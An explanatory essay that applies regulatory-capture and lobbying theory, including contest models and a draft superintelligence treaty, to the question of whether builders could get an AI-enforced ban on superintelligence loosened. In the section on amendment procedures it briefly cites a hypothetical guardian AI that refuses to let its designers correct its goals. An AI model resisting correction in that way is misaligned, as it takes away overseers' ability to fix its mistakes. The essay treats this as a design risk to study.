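# Regulatory capture by would-be builders: could lobbying loosen an AI-enforced technology ban?

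## What would an AI-enforced ban be, and who could change it?

An AI-enforced ban is a prohibition on building a dangerous technology in which an AI system, rather than a police force or an inspectorate, finds and stops violations. The idea comes from writing on the long-term risks of technology, and the usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task. The enforcing system, called an *AI guardian*, would have the power and a standing instruction to hold everyone to a set of rules, possibly forever. Some designs also give a group of people or states, called the *amendment body*, the right to change those rules.

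Firms, investors, researchers and states that would gain from building the banned technology (the *would-be builders*) could hardly overpower a guardian of this kind, but they could lobby the amendment body, which controls the guardian's instructions. They would ask for a *loosening*, meaning repeal, an exemption, a higher threshold or a narrower definition. Political scientists and economists have studied this sort of pressure on ordinary regulators since the 1950s, and they call it *regulatory capture* when it succeeds.

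No AI guardian exists, so evidence about how lobbying over one might work has to come from human regulators, draft treaties and what AI companies do today.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually detailed description of such a ban. He imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a massive contingent of robots. Its built-in goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its other work. Goertzel reasoned that nobody can halt technical progress, that progress lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and that human monitoring will not keep up. The AI would give people time to prepare for the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds our own.

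The AI nanny proposed in Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, would be strongly inhibited from rewriting its own goals and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. The second inhibition would give humanity some power to amend the ban, but the nanny itself would have to estimate what the majority would oppose. It would also hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary, though the paper allowed for a version that never gives up control.

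Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would mean solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe, so the shortcut would save little work. Their objection is recorded on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a narrower guardian, the "gatekeeper". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligence whose one goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. In this scenario, robots with slightly subhuman intelligence are common, but technological progress is "forever stymied". Tegmark also describes a scenario called "1984", in which a human surveillance state enforces much the same ban.

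How long could a guardian last? In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that an institution run by human-level AI could pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years, and their sample goals include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI minds can store the goal in enough detail to judge cases that the founders never foresaw. Digital copies need not decay, because the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as their number grows.
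- AI systems would do all the institution's work, so it would not depend on human staff who age, die or join a coup. If a working system's values seemed to drift, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgment, or poll many copies and take the majority view.
- An institution with uncontested military and economic power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

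The part about AI staff is the least certain. It requires a solution to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody has one yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think enough time and effort could produce one, but they say explicitly that they are arguing for feasibility, not likelihood.

More recent writing has moved from global nannies towards treaties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "treaty bots" that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two countries. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative forum post, goes further and describes rival powers handing their weapons to an AI, on the grounds that it could guarantee to follow a set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. A much more modest legal proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, concerns AI agents that carry out a state's orders unless an order would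 breach a designated treaty. Those agents would restrain only the state that runs them, and even this version faces open technical and legal problems.

### Why leave anyone the power to amend?

There are two good reasons to include an amendment procedure, even though the point of a guardian is that nobody can persuade it to stop enforcing the ban.

The first rules may be wrong. Goertzel considered a case in which the designers notice a mistake in the machine's goals and try to correct it, but the machine won't let them. Goertzel proposed adding a goal that the machine stay open to the possibility that it has misread its other goals, but conceded that it might misread that one too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines guarantees that the United States could give other countries about its AI systems, raises the same problem. Many researchers think the ability to modify an AI's goals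 is necessary for avoiding accidents, and a permanent guarantee deliberately removes that ability. A technique that can make good principles permanent can do the same for "poorly chosen or malicious principles".

A rule may also have to change to keep the same effect as circumstances change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban based on how much computation goes into training an AI. Algorithms keep improving, so a given amount of computation yields a more capable system each year. A limit that nobody could amend would let through more and more dangerous systems, even if nobody had lobbied for it. Later evidence might also show that the limit blocks harmless work, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and Scher and colleagues set it conservatively low. They want the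 halt to last only until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, so they hope that someone will eventually loosen the ban.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise: an institution that is stable against everything "except for a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting. An amendment body is one such exception, but the better the rest of the institution resists change, the more valuable this exception becomes to anyone who wants to end the ban.

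### A concrete text: the draft superintelligence treaty

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its website includes a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not policymakers. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and requires states to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. It also creates an agency with three organs. The Conference of the Parties includes all member states. The Executive Council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, does the daily work.

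The rules for changing the treaty are mostly in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, with some in the articles on the agency and on training. They depend on what someone wants to change:

| What changes | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The articles, their purposes or the voting rules | All member states | One third must agree to consider the amendment; then all must accept it, with no negative vote |
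| Definitions, thresholds and methods of implementation | Executive Council, on a proposal from the Secretariat | A majority |
| Exemptions for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles | Executive Council | Two thirds, for activities the Director-General deems safe |
| Urgent changes to thresholds and research limits, where delay is a security risk | Director-General | Nothing further for 30 days; after that, the Council's approval |

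Amending the treaty itself is very hard because any one state can block an amendment. The Council can speed up the process by recommending a proposal, which then takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days. But changing the 10²⁴ limit takes only a majority vote, and raising it far enough would permit what the treaty is meant to forbid.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a different division of power. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), amendments need consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so two governments decide on amendments instead of every state in the treaty. A technical body updates most definitions, subject to the Council's veto. Scher and colleagues favour a small Council because the agreement can then adapt faster. They accept that the political will for any such agreement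 does not yet exist.

Both texts are only analogues of an AI-enforced ban. Their enforcers are states and human inspectors, who use cameras, chip registers, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state may also withdraw from the book's treaty on twelve months' notice, although it must first give up its large chip clusters. A would-be builder who dislikes such a treaty could hide a data centre, win over the national agency that polices research, or press the government to withdraw. An AI guardian that worked as its proponents imagine would block all of these routes, leaving only amendment. Builders would then probably put the money and effort they would otherwise spread across the other routes into changing the ban's terms.

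### When is a loosening capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated or would-be regulated group steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a similar definition that refers to the regulated industry, but notes that other interests can capture a rule too.

In the older theory, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, established firms acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Would-be builders instead want regulation loosened. Carpenter and Moss call success at this "corrosive capture", in which organised firms make a rule weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive pressure is probably now much more common than the older kind.

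People throw the word "capture" around freely, and Carpenter and Moss think that most diagnoses rest on too little. They ask anyone who alleges capture to supply three things:

1. A benchmark: an account of the public interest definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants.
3. Deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

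An industry's motive doesn't prove that it captured a regulator, and neither does its gain from a decision, because nearly every decision benefits somebody. In 1927, for example, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later scholars treated this as a textbook case of established stations shutting out competition. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, according to Moss and Carpenter. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had backed the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception.

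In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) draws on 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that groups are more likely to call a process captured when they don't get their way. Any loosening of a ban on superintelligence would anger some groups, so their complaints alone would be weak evidence of capture.

Ten years after the draft treaty takes effect, the Council could raise the training limit tenfold following a long campaign by AI laboratories. The laboratories would gain, and they would plainly have acted with intent, but whether this was capture would still depend on the benchmark. If a decade of safety research had shown that systems of the new size are harmless and useful in medicine, the Council would have decided correctly and the laboratories would happen to be right. If the evidence had not changed, or if only the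 laboratories' own staff vouched for it, the case for capture would be much stronger.

The benchmark is also the hardest of the three to supply. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to infer the public interest from the repeated choices of democratic majorities or from a calculation of costs and benefits. For an amendment body, majority choice is close to a circular test, because the body's vote is what is under suspicion. A cost-benefit calculation needs a probability that the technology ends in disaster, and experts disagree about that. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Two honest council members could vote in opposite ways based on such estimates. The ban's stated purpose may be a more workable benchmark. Under the draft treaty, a change that makes unsafe superintelligence more likely departs from that purpose, regardless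 of who asked for it.

Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express algebraically. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is at least *η* and strong if it is less. They suspect that strong capture is rare and that most agencies do more good than harm despite some undue influence. That is encouraging for food safety, where one lax standard does some harm but leaves most of the benefit intact. It may not apply to a technology that could kill everyone if somebody built it once. Nearly all of *B* would then come from preventing anyone from ever building it unsafely, so a single badly judged exemption could make *C* almost as large as *B*.

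## Why would a few builders outweigh the whole public?

If everyone on Earth voted according to their own interests on whether to loosen a ban on superintelligence, a handful of AI companies would have little chance. But the decision would rest with an amendment body, whose members hear mostly from people who make the effort to approach them. The economic theory of regulation is largely about who makes that effort. It contrasts a *concentrated interest*, a stake shared by a few parties and important to each, with a *diffuse interest*, a stake spread over so many people that none of them has reason to pay to defend it.

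### Free riding in large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational. Social scientists used to assume that they would.

Suppose a ban is worth $100 to each of eight billion people. If everyone gave $10 to a campaign to keep it, the campaign would have $80 billion, and everyone might come out well ahead. But each person has a reason to keep the $10. If the others give enough, that person gets the ban anyway, and if they don't, another $10 won't save it. Leaving others to pay for a benefit you'll get anyway is called *free riding*, and when everyone does it, the campaign gets nothing. Olson held that people free ride even when everyone in the group agrees on what they want and how to get it.

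Olson saw two ways to get the members of a large group to contribute. Someone can force them to pay, as a state does with taxes, or offer them a separate reward that only contributors receive. He thought large lobbies such as labour unions got their political power as a by-product of the other things they do for their members.

Small groups are better placed to act because one member may gain enough to make acting alone worthwhile. That member then pays most of the cost while the smaller members benefit and contribute little, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes at length a similar argument about tariffs that Vilfredo Pareto made before Olson. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will fight hard for it and the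 thousand will barely resist.

Olson was writing about economic groups and considered his theory not particularly useful for studying philanthropic ones. This limits its use here, because charities would probably do much of the work of defending a ban.

### What industries want and politicians supply

Olson explained why a large group stays quiet. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler explained what a small group gains from regulation, which he treated as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. A political party needs votes and resources, and in return the industry can provide campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers.

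The people who lose from a policy mostly don't try to influence it, because they vote rarely, on many issues at once, and finding out how much they lose from any one policy is usually more trouble than it is worth. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which by his account cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He was sure that voters would reject it in a direct and informed vote. But a politician who opposed it would make a determined enemy of the oil industry and win few votes, because hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on oil quotas.

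Politicians could supply would-be builders with a loosening in the same way.

Stigler's best-known evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and railways had good reason to like tight limits, because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler expected a state to allow heavier trucks if many of its farmers owned them, if its rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and if it had good roads. He ran a regression across the 48 states with a predictor for each of these:

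- trucks per thousand farm workers
- the average length of a rail haul
- the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface

Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks (R² = 0.502). All three had effects in the expected direction and were statistically significant. Each extra hundred miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks the fit was much worse (R² = 0.243), and the coefficient on road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

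This is decent evidence that economic interests help to shape rules, but weaker evidence that a small group beats the public. A regulator acting in the public interest would consider road quality too, and farmers were not a small group. Stigler also didn't measure lobbying. The weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are more telling. Both states let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway, a difference that is hard to explain by safety.

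Stigler's other test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results. He called them "not robust", and more than half of the coefficients were not significant. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, preferred Stigler's approach to its rivals but complained that it was "so spongy" that almost any observation could be made to fit.

### Why politicians stop short of what the industry wants

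In Stigler's account, one group wins and everybody else loses. Sam Peltzman argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that a politician who wants as much support as possible will not give any group everything it wants.

Peltzman's politician sets a regulated price, *p*. Political support, *M*, falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and increases with the industry's profit, *π*. Profit in turn depends on the price through a function *f*, which climbs to a peak at the price a monopolist would choose. Support is greatest where

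∂*M*/∂*π* = −(∂*M*/∂*p*) ÷ (∂*f*/∂*p*)

The left side is the support one more dollar of industry profit brings. The right side is the support the politician would gain by cutting the price just enough to cost the industry a dollar. If the two differ, the politician can gain support by changing the price. At the monopolist's price, a tiny cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers, so the politician always makes it. The regulated price therefore ends up below the price the industry would prefer.

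The same reasoning works for a ban if the price is replaced with the degree of loosening, *x*, which runs from 0 (the ban is intact) to 1 (the builders have all they want). Support is now *M*(*x*, *π*), and the condition becomes

∂*M*/∂*π* × *π*′(*x*) = −∂*M*/∂*x*

where *π*′(*x*) is the extra profit from loosening a little more. The amendment body, if its members think like Peltzman's politician, keeps loosening until the support it gains from the builders for the next small step equals the support it loses from everyone else.

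In a made-up example, suppose that loosening the ban by *x* gives the builders a total profit of 200*x* − 100*x*² billion dollars, which peaks at $100 billion when *x* = 1. Suppose also that public resentment cancels out as much support as 100*x*² billion dollars of profit would bring. Net support is then 200*x* − 200*x*², which is greatest at *x* = 0.5, so the body loosens the ban halfway and the builders get $75 billion of their possible $100 billion.

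In that example the public hardly minds the first small step, so the body always takes it. If resentment were 200*x*, the first step would lose as much support as it gained, and the best choice would be to leave the ban alone. So a lot depends on how people react to the first exemption or the first modest rise in a threshold, and builders would benefit from starting with one that sounds harmless.

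Peltzman's result is also less comforting for a ban than for a price, because half a loosening may already permit the dangerous training runs.

His working hypothesis was that regulation tends to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms, because politicians spread both losses and gains across both groups. If it is right, an amendment body would be most receptive to builders during a slump.

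Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) gave the losers a more active role, with groups on both sides pressing for influence. In his model, the outcome depends partly on how efficiently each group can produce pressure. It also depends on *deadweight cost*, the value that a policy destroys rather than transfers between groups. A higher deadweight cost discourages the group that benefits and encourages opposition from the group that pays. Becker concluded that competition between groups explains both why governments sometimes correct market failures and why they sometimes favour the powerful.

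Evidence from taxation gives this some support. In *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, Becker and Mulligan (2003) studied a broad sample of countries between 1973 and 1990 and found larger governments where taxes were broad-based and fairly flat. They argue that taxpayers resist such taxes less than they resist more wasteful ones.

Becker's theory implies strong resistance to a loosening that harms the public far more than it benefits the builders, because such a loosening would be very wasteful. But people can resist waste only if they have some means of acting together. Taxpayers have parties, business associations and newspapers that already care about taxes. Olson argued that most large groups have no such means.

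### Imposing a ban and loosening it

All of this makes it puzzling that a ban could ever pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a useful way to think about it, which DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, summarises in a review of a book that Wilson edited. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by who gains and who pays:

| | Costs widely spread | Costs concentrated |
|---|---|---|
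| **Benefits widely spread** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Benefits concentrated** | Client politics | Interest group politics |

According to Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson's scheme classifies *changes* in policy. The same ban can therefore fall into two categories. Imposing it puts the costs on a few companies and spreads the benefits over everyone, which is entrepreneurial politics. Loosening it benefits those few companies and spreads the costs over everyone, which is client politics, the category in which capture is easiest to imagine.

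History suggests that the entrepreneurial kind can succeed. In an essay written fifty years after Stigler's article and quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman points out that environmental, workplace and product safety rules spread quickly in the 1970s although the affected industries invariably resisted them. He thinks industries often fail to stop regulation from starting but usually play a prominent part in what the agencies do afterwards. A ban might likewise pass after a frightening accident, and ten years later the only people still attending the meetings might be those who want an exemption.

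Loosening the ban would fall into the interest group box if it had a well-organised opponent. Stigler's licensing data contain a small example. Most of the occupations he studied served the general public, but vets had an identifiable group of customers, livestock farmers, who would pay more if licensing kept other vets out. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later.

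Wilson himself thought capture theory much too simple. He was struck by regulatory agencies' "defensive, threat-avoiding" instincts. An official who fears being blamed for a disaster has a reason to refuse the builders even without public pressure.

### A contest with numbers

Economists often model lobbying as a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The model is crude, but it shows how much free riding could matter.

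If five builders would each gain $20 billion from loosening the ban and eight billion people would each lose $100, the builders would gain $100 billion in total and the public would lose $800 billion. A body that added up the costs and benefits would therefore refuse to loosen it.

Let *X* be what the builders' side spends and *Y* what the ban's defenders spend. The builders win with probability *X*/(*X* + *Y*). For a builder with a stake of *v*, one more dollar of spending raises the expected gain by

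*v* × *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)²

and is worth spending as long as this comes to more than a dollar. The member of a group with the largest stake still finds another dollar worthwhile after everyone with a smaller stake has stopped. In equilibrium, therefore, only the keenest member of each side spends anything, and the others ride free. If *b* is the largest stake among the builders and *d* the largest among the defenders, the two sides' spending is in the ratio *b* to *d*, and the chance of a loosening is

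*b*/(*b* + *d*)

Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, show that when two groups compete over something like a new airport, only the people with the most at stake on each side spend anything, provided that nobody finds it worthwhile to sabotage their own group. Baik (2016), in *Contests with Alternative Public‐Good Prizes*, finds the same spending pattern in a model closer to the case of a ban, where a decision-maker chooses between two outcomes that affect everyone.

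In the example, *b* is $20 billion and *d* is $100, so the builders lose only about once in 200 million tries. Together they spend only about $100, because the other side spends practically nothing. (All five builders have the same stake, so the model determines their total spending but not how they split it.) A small lobbying budget could therefore mean that the builders have no influence, or that nobody is opposing them.

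If the model also includes one safety funder, perhaps a wealthy philanthropist, who would give up $5 billion to keep the ban, the builders' chance falls to 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. Their spending rises to $3.2 billion, against the funder's $0.8 billion. The funder alone does more to protect the ban than the other eight billion people together. Still, it isn't a very good bargain to pay $0.8 billion for a one-in-five chance of saving something worth $5 billion. A second funder with the same stake would add nothing, since in this model the two would spend $0.8 billion between them.

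The builders free ride on each other too, which helps the ban. Five companies could fairly easily set up a trade association and act as one, and then the odds change again:

| Who acts together | Largest stake for loosening | Largest stake against | Chance of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 billion | $100 | Over 99.9999% |
| Nobody, but a safety funder joins in | $20 billion | $5 billion | 80% |
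| The builders, against the funder alone | $100 billion | $5 billion | 95% |
| The builders, against the whole public without the funder | $100 billion | $800 billion | 11% |

The last row shows what would happen without free riding. The public would win about eight times in nine.

Oliver and Marwell (1988) give a reason to think a safety funder is a realistic addition. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, they argue that if a shared benefit costs about the same however many people enjoy it, larger groups should act *more* often, because they are more likely to include a "critical mass" of people who are both very interested and well resourced. The cost of lobbying an amendment body doesn't depend much on how many people the ban protects, so a ban that protects eight billion people is more likely to have a worried billionaire behind it than one that protects eight thousand.

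The model's exact figures deserve little trust. The builders' budget jumps from $100 to $3.2 billion because someone starts opposing them, and it isn't clear that real groups respond to each other this way. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* tested the idea on pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the results did not support the hypothesis that they respond to their opponents' pressure.

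A bigger problem is that the lottery leaves out the amendment body's own judgment. The body's members could read the evidence and refuse, however many tickets the builders held. The 99.9999% is best read as the builders' advantage in a body that simply gives way to pressure.

### When large numbers help

The lottery also assumes that each extra dollar is as hard to give as the one before. Esteban and Ray dropped this assumption, and their results contradict Olson's.

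Esteban and Ray use an elasticity, *α*, to measure how steeply the cost of effort rises. It is the percentage increase in marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, when effort increases by one percent. *α* is zero if marginal cost is constant and one if total cost grows with the square of effort. They proved that when *α* is above one, a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one, even if the prize is a fixed sum that the members have to divide. If the prize doesn't shrink when more people share it, as with the protection of a ban, any steady rise in marginal cost is enough to give the larger group the better chance.

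A thousand people can each write one letter easily, but one person writing a thousand letters will find the last few hundred very hard. Members of the larger group still free ride, and each does less than a member of a small group would, but there are so many of them that their combined effort is greater.

In the example without the safety funder, quadratic costs for everyone cut the builders' chance from near certainty to about 26%. But this calculation gives a company the same cost curve as a private citizen. Each builder puts in more than 500 million times as much effort as an ordinary person, so its marginal cost is more than 500 million times as high. That might be reasonable if lobbying consisted of hours of someone's time, but a company with $20 billion at stake pays in money, and the last million dollars it spends is about as much of a burden as the first.

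Esteban and Ray expect rising costs to matter most for poorer groups, who give time and cannot easily borrow, and least for rich groups, who can replace effort with money. The conflict over a ban would probably involve one of each. Suppose the builders' cost per dollar of effort is constant while the public's costs are quadratic, with an ordinary person's marginal cost reaching a dollar per dollar of effort once that person has given $100. The builders then win about 99.4% of the time. The public's greater numbers raise its chance of winning from one in 200 million to about 0.6%, which is still too low to rely on.

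Another reason for caution is that Esteban and Ray's model treats the first bit of effort as no burden, so everyone contributes something. But Stigler's voters have to learn what is happening before they can act. If understanding a proposed change to a compute threshold takes an evening, most people will sensibly not bother.

An organisation can spare them some of that work. Posner observed that ten thousand people giving $1 each raise as much as ten firms giving $1,000 each, so a large group can match a small one with very modest contributions if it can collect them. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Organizing for Collective Action*, studied groups whose members don't know how much the others care. They found that organisation cannot change the limit that a group's probability of success approaches as the group grows. But when that limit is zero, the probability falls far more slowly in a well-organised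 group, so even very large groups can have a fair chance with quite simple arrangements.

### Is a risk of catastrophe diffuse?

Oil quotas cost each American a few dollars a month. If loosening the ban ended in catastrophe, people would die, so it seems odd to call both harms "costs."

The two cases differ in the size of the individual loss. Suppose someone considers their own death as bad as losing $10 million, and loosening the ban adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. That person's expected loss is $10,000, a hundred times as much as in the example. If everyone felt the same way, the total would be $80 trillion, against the builders' $100 billion.

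In the lottery contest, though, this barely matters. The builders still win more than 99.9999% of the time when *d* is $10,000 instead of $100. A self-interested giver cares how much the gift changes the outcome. If giving $100 lowers the chance of a loosening by one in a billion, the gift is worth a thousandth of a cent to someone with $10,000 at stake. The interest is therefore still diffuse for the purposes of lobbying, because no one person has a reason to pay to prevent the loss, even though it is large for each of them.

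Real people do not behave quite like this. They give to charities, sign petitions and march, often knowing that one more marcher makes no difference. Fear for their children also motivates people more than the price of petrol does. Olson admitted that altruistic people might act for their group but thought this usually did not matter in practice. That seems too dismissive when everyone's survival is at stake, although nobody knows how many people would keep up their efforts through decades in which nothing went wrong.

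The prospect of a large personal loss probably affects how people vote more than how much they donate. Stigler thought that politics filters out weak preferences but implements "all strongly felt preferences of majorities". If most people came to see a loosening as a threat to their lives, an elected government would have good reason to vote against it in the amendment body. In Peltzman's terms, even a small first step would lose the government too much support. A diffuse interest may therefore have its best chance of winning when the risk is catastrophic.

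It would have to be strongly felt, however. A proposal to raise a limit on training computation is technical, and the danger it adds is uncertain and disputed among experts. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, in a discussion of Wilson's four types that DeLong cites, asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. His question applies to a ban on superintelligence, because the builders can estimate their profits fairly well, while the public's loss might be nothing at all or everything, and people find it hard to get angry about a loss that may never happen.

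The builders who keep lobbying for a loosening will tend to be those who expect a large profit and think the risk is low. In Baik's model, the gap between how much a person values the two possible outcomes drives their lobbying. A catastrophe would kill the builders too, so any builder who expected a loosening to cause one would lobby to keep the ban. But builders will disagree about the danger, as everyone else does, and only those who think it serious will drop out or change sides. If an amendment body relied on the remaining lobbyists for technical advice, it would be hearing from the people least worried about the disaster it was meant to prevent.

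## Would firms not yet allowed to build lobby as hard as established ones?

The railways and oil companies in Stigler's examples already had profits to protect. If a ban on superintelligence worked, nobody would be selling superintelligence, so its would-be builders would be lobbying for profits they had never earned. The builders in the contest model each knew that a loosening would bring them $20 billion, and they could pay for a campaign. Real builders might not be sure of the gain or have the money to campaign for it.

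### No revenue and uncertain gains

A firm with nothing to sell has to raise or borrow the money it spends on lobbying. In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) mention a model by Brainard and Verdier in which growing industries do badly in politics because they can't borrow enough to lobby.

They also describe an argument by Fernandez and Rodrik about reforms whose winners nobody can identify beforehand. Suppose a reform would help an industry that employs 45% of workers and hurt one that employs the other 55%, and enough people would then change jobs to put 60% of workers in the industry that gains. Most people would end up better off. But each worker in the losing industry has only a 15-in-55 chance of moving, so a majority may oppose the reform.

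Would-be builders have a similar problem. If twenty laboratories each have an equal chance of being one of the five that make $20 billion, each laboratory's expected gain is $5 billion. In the contest against a safety funder with $5 billion at stake, that cuts the chance of a loosening from 80% to 50%. But founders of AI laboratories are probably confident about their own chances, and if most of them expect to be among the five, the uncertainty will discourage them much less.

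### Profits that newcomers would take

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud try to explain why governments so often protect failing industries. In the United States and Europe, the most protected industries include farming, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, all of which have been declining for decades. Growing industries get less help, which is odd because they ought to have more money for lobbying.

Their explanation turns on the costs of entering an industry that a firm can't recover if it leaves, such as product development and training. Suppose these come to $10 billion:

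- In a growing industry, new firms keep arriving until each firm is worth about $10 billion. If the existing firms then win a favour that raises this to $12 billion, outsiders will pay $10 billion to get in, and competition will push the value back down to $10 billion. The existing firms have lobbied for nothing.
- In a declining industry, a firm might be worth only $6 billion. The same favour raises this to $8 billion, which is still less than the cost of entry. Nobody new arrives, and the existing firms keep the whole gain.

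Losers therefore lobby harder. The effect is stronger if newcomers don't share the cost of lobbying at first, because existing firms in a growing industry then end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

Most of the evidence concerns tariffs. Several studies that Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud review found that industries with shrinking employment or rising import competition received more protection. In preliminary work on American lobbying budgets, falling demand alone had no significant effect on spending, although in some versions of the analysis it was associated with more lobbying in industries with large unrecoverable investments.

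A general repeal of a ban on superintelligence would put would-be builders in the position of the growing industry, because any company could enter. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few firms build the most advanced systems, but expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. On those figures, a leader's advantage would be large but brief. That would not deter a builder who expected the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent lead, and such a builder might be the most worrying.

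The theory implies a different answer for the first years of a ban. A ban that took effect today would suddenly turn a growing industry into a shrinking one. AI companies would own data centres and chips bought for training runs that were now illegal, and these would be worth far less than they had cost. A modest loosening of the ban would then raise their value without tempting anyone to build more. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud expect the hardest lobbying under these conditions, which would last until the chips were obsolete.

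### A licence is worth more than a repeal

Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry with political power will usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because it would have to share the cash with a growing number of rivals. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud similarly conclude that if nobody can enter, every industry gains from lobbying, whether it is growing or shrinking.

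Would-be builders will probably prefer exclusive licences and narrow exemptions to general repeal. For instance, they might propose letting "certified laboratories" with ten years of safe operation exceed the training limit, which would exclude new companies for at least their first ten years.

A request to license only a few inspected laboratories would sound responsible, and it might even be the safer option, since three laboratories are easier to watch than three hundred. An amendment body would find it harder to refuse than a repeal. Once licensed, the firms would also have a reason to keep the ban in place for everyone else.

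Under the draft superintelligence treaty, granting an exemption takes more Council votes than raising the training limit. But a higher limit is partly exclusive too, because a hundredfold increase in permitted computation helps only companies that can afford to use it.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud recommend that governments never combine help for an industry with limits on entry, because the combination attracts more lobbying. That advice is sensible for steel, but it has a drawback for superintelligence. Although requiring any loosening of the ban to apply to everyone would weaken each builder's incentive to lobby, a loosening that passed would let in many more builders.

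### What is the prize worth, and who would pay to win it?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated the value of general-purpose AI that could give everyone on Earth a comfortable standard of living by the norms of rich countries. World income would rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra income has a present value of

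($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

Russell's figure is the benefit to the whole world, and competition would pass most of it on to customers. But if the builders kept 1%, they would gain $135 trillion, more than a thousand times the $100 billion in the contest example. The figure also holds only if the AI does what people want, which supporters of a ban doubt.

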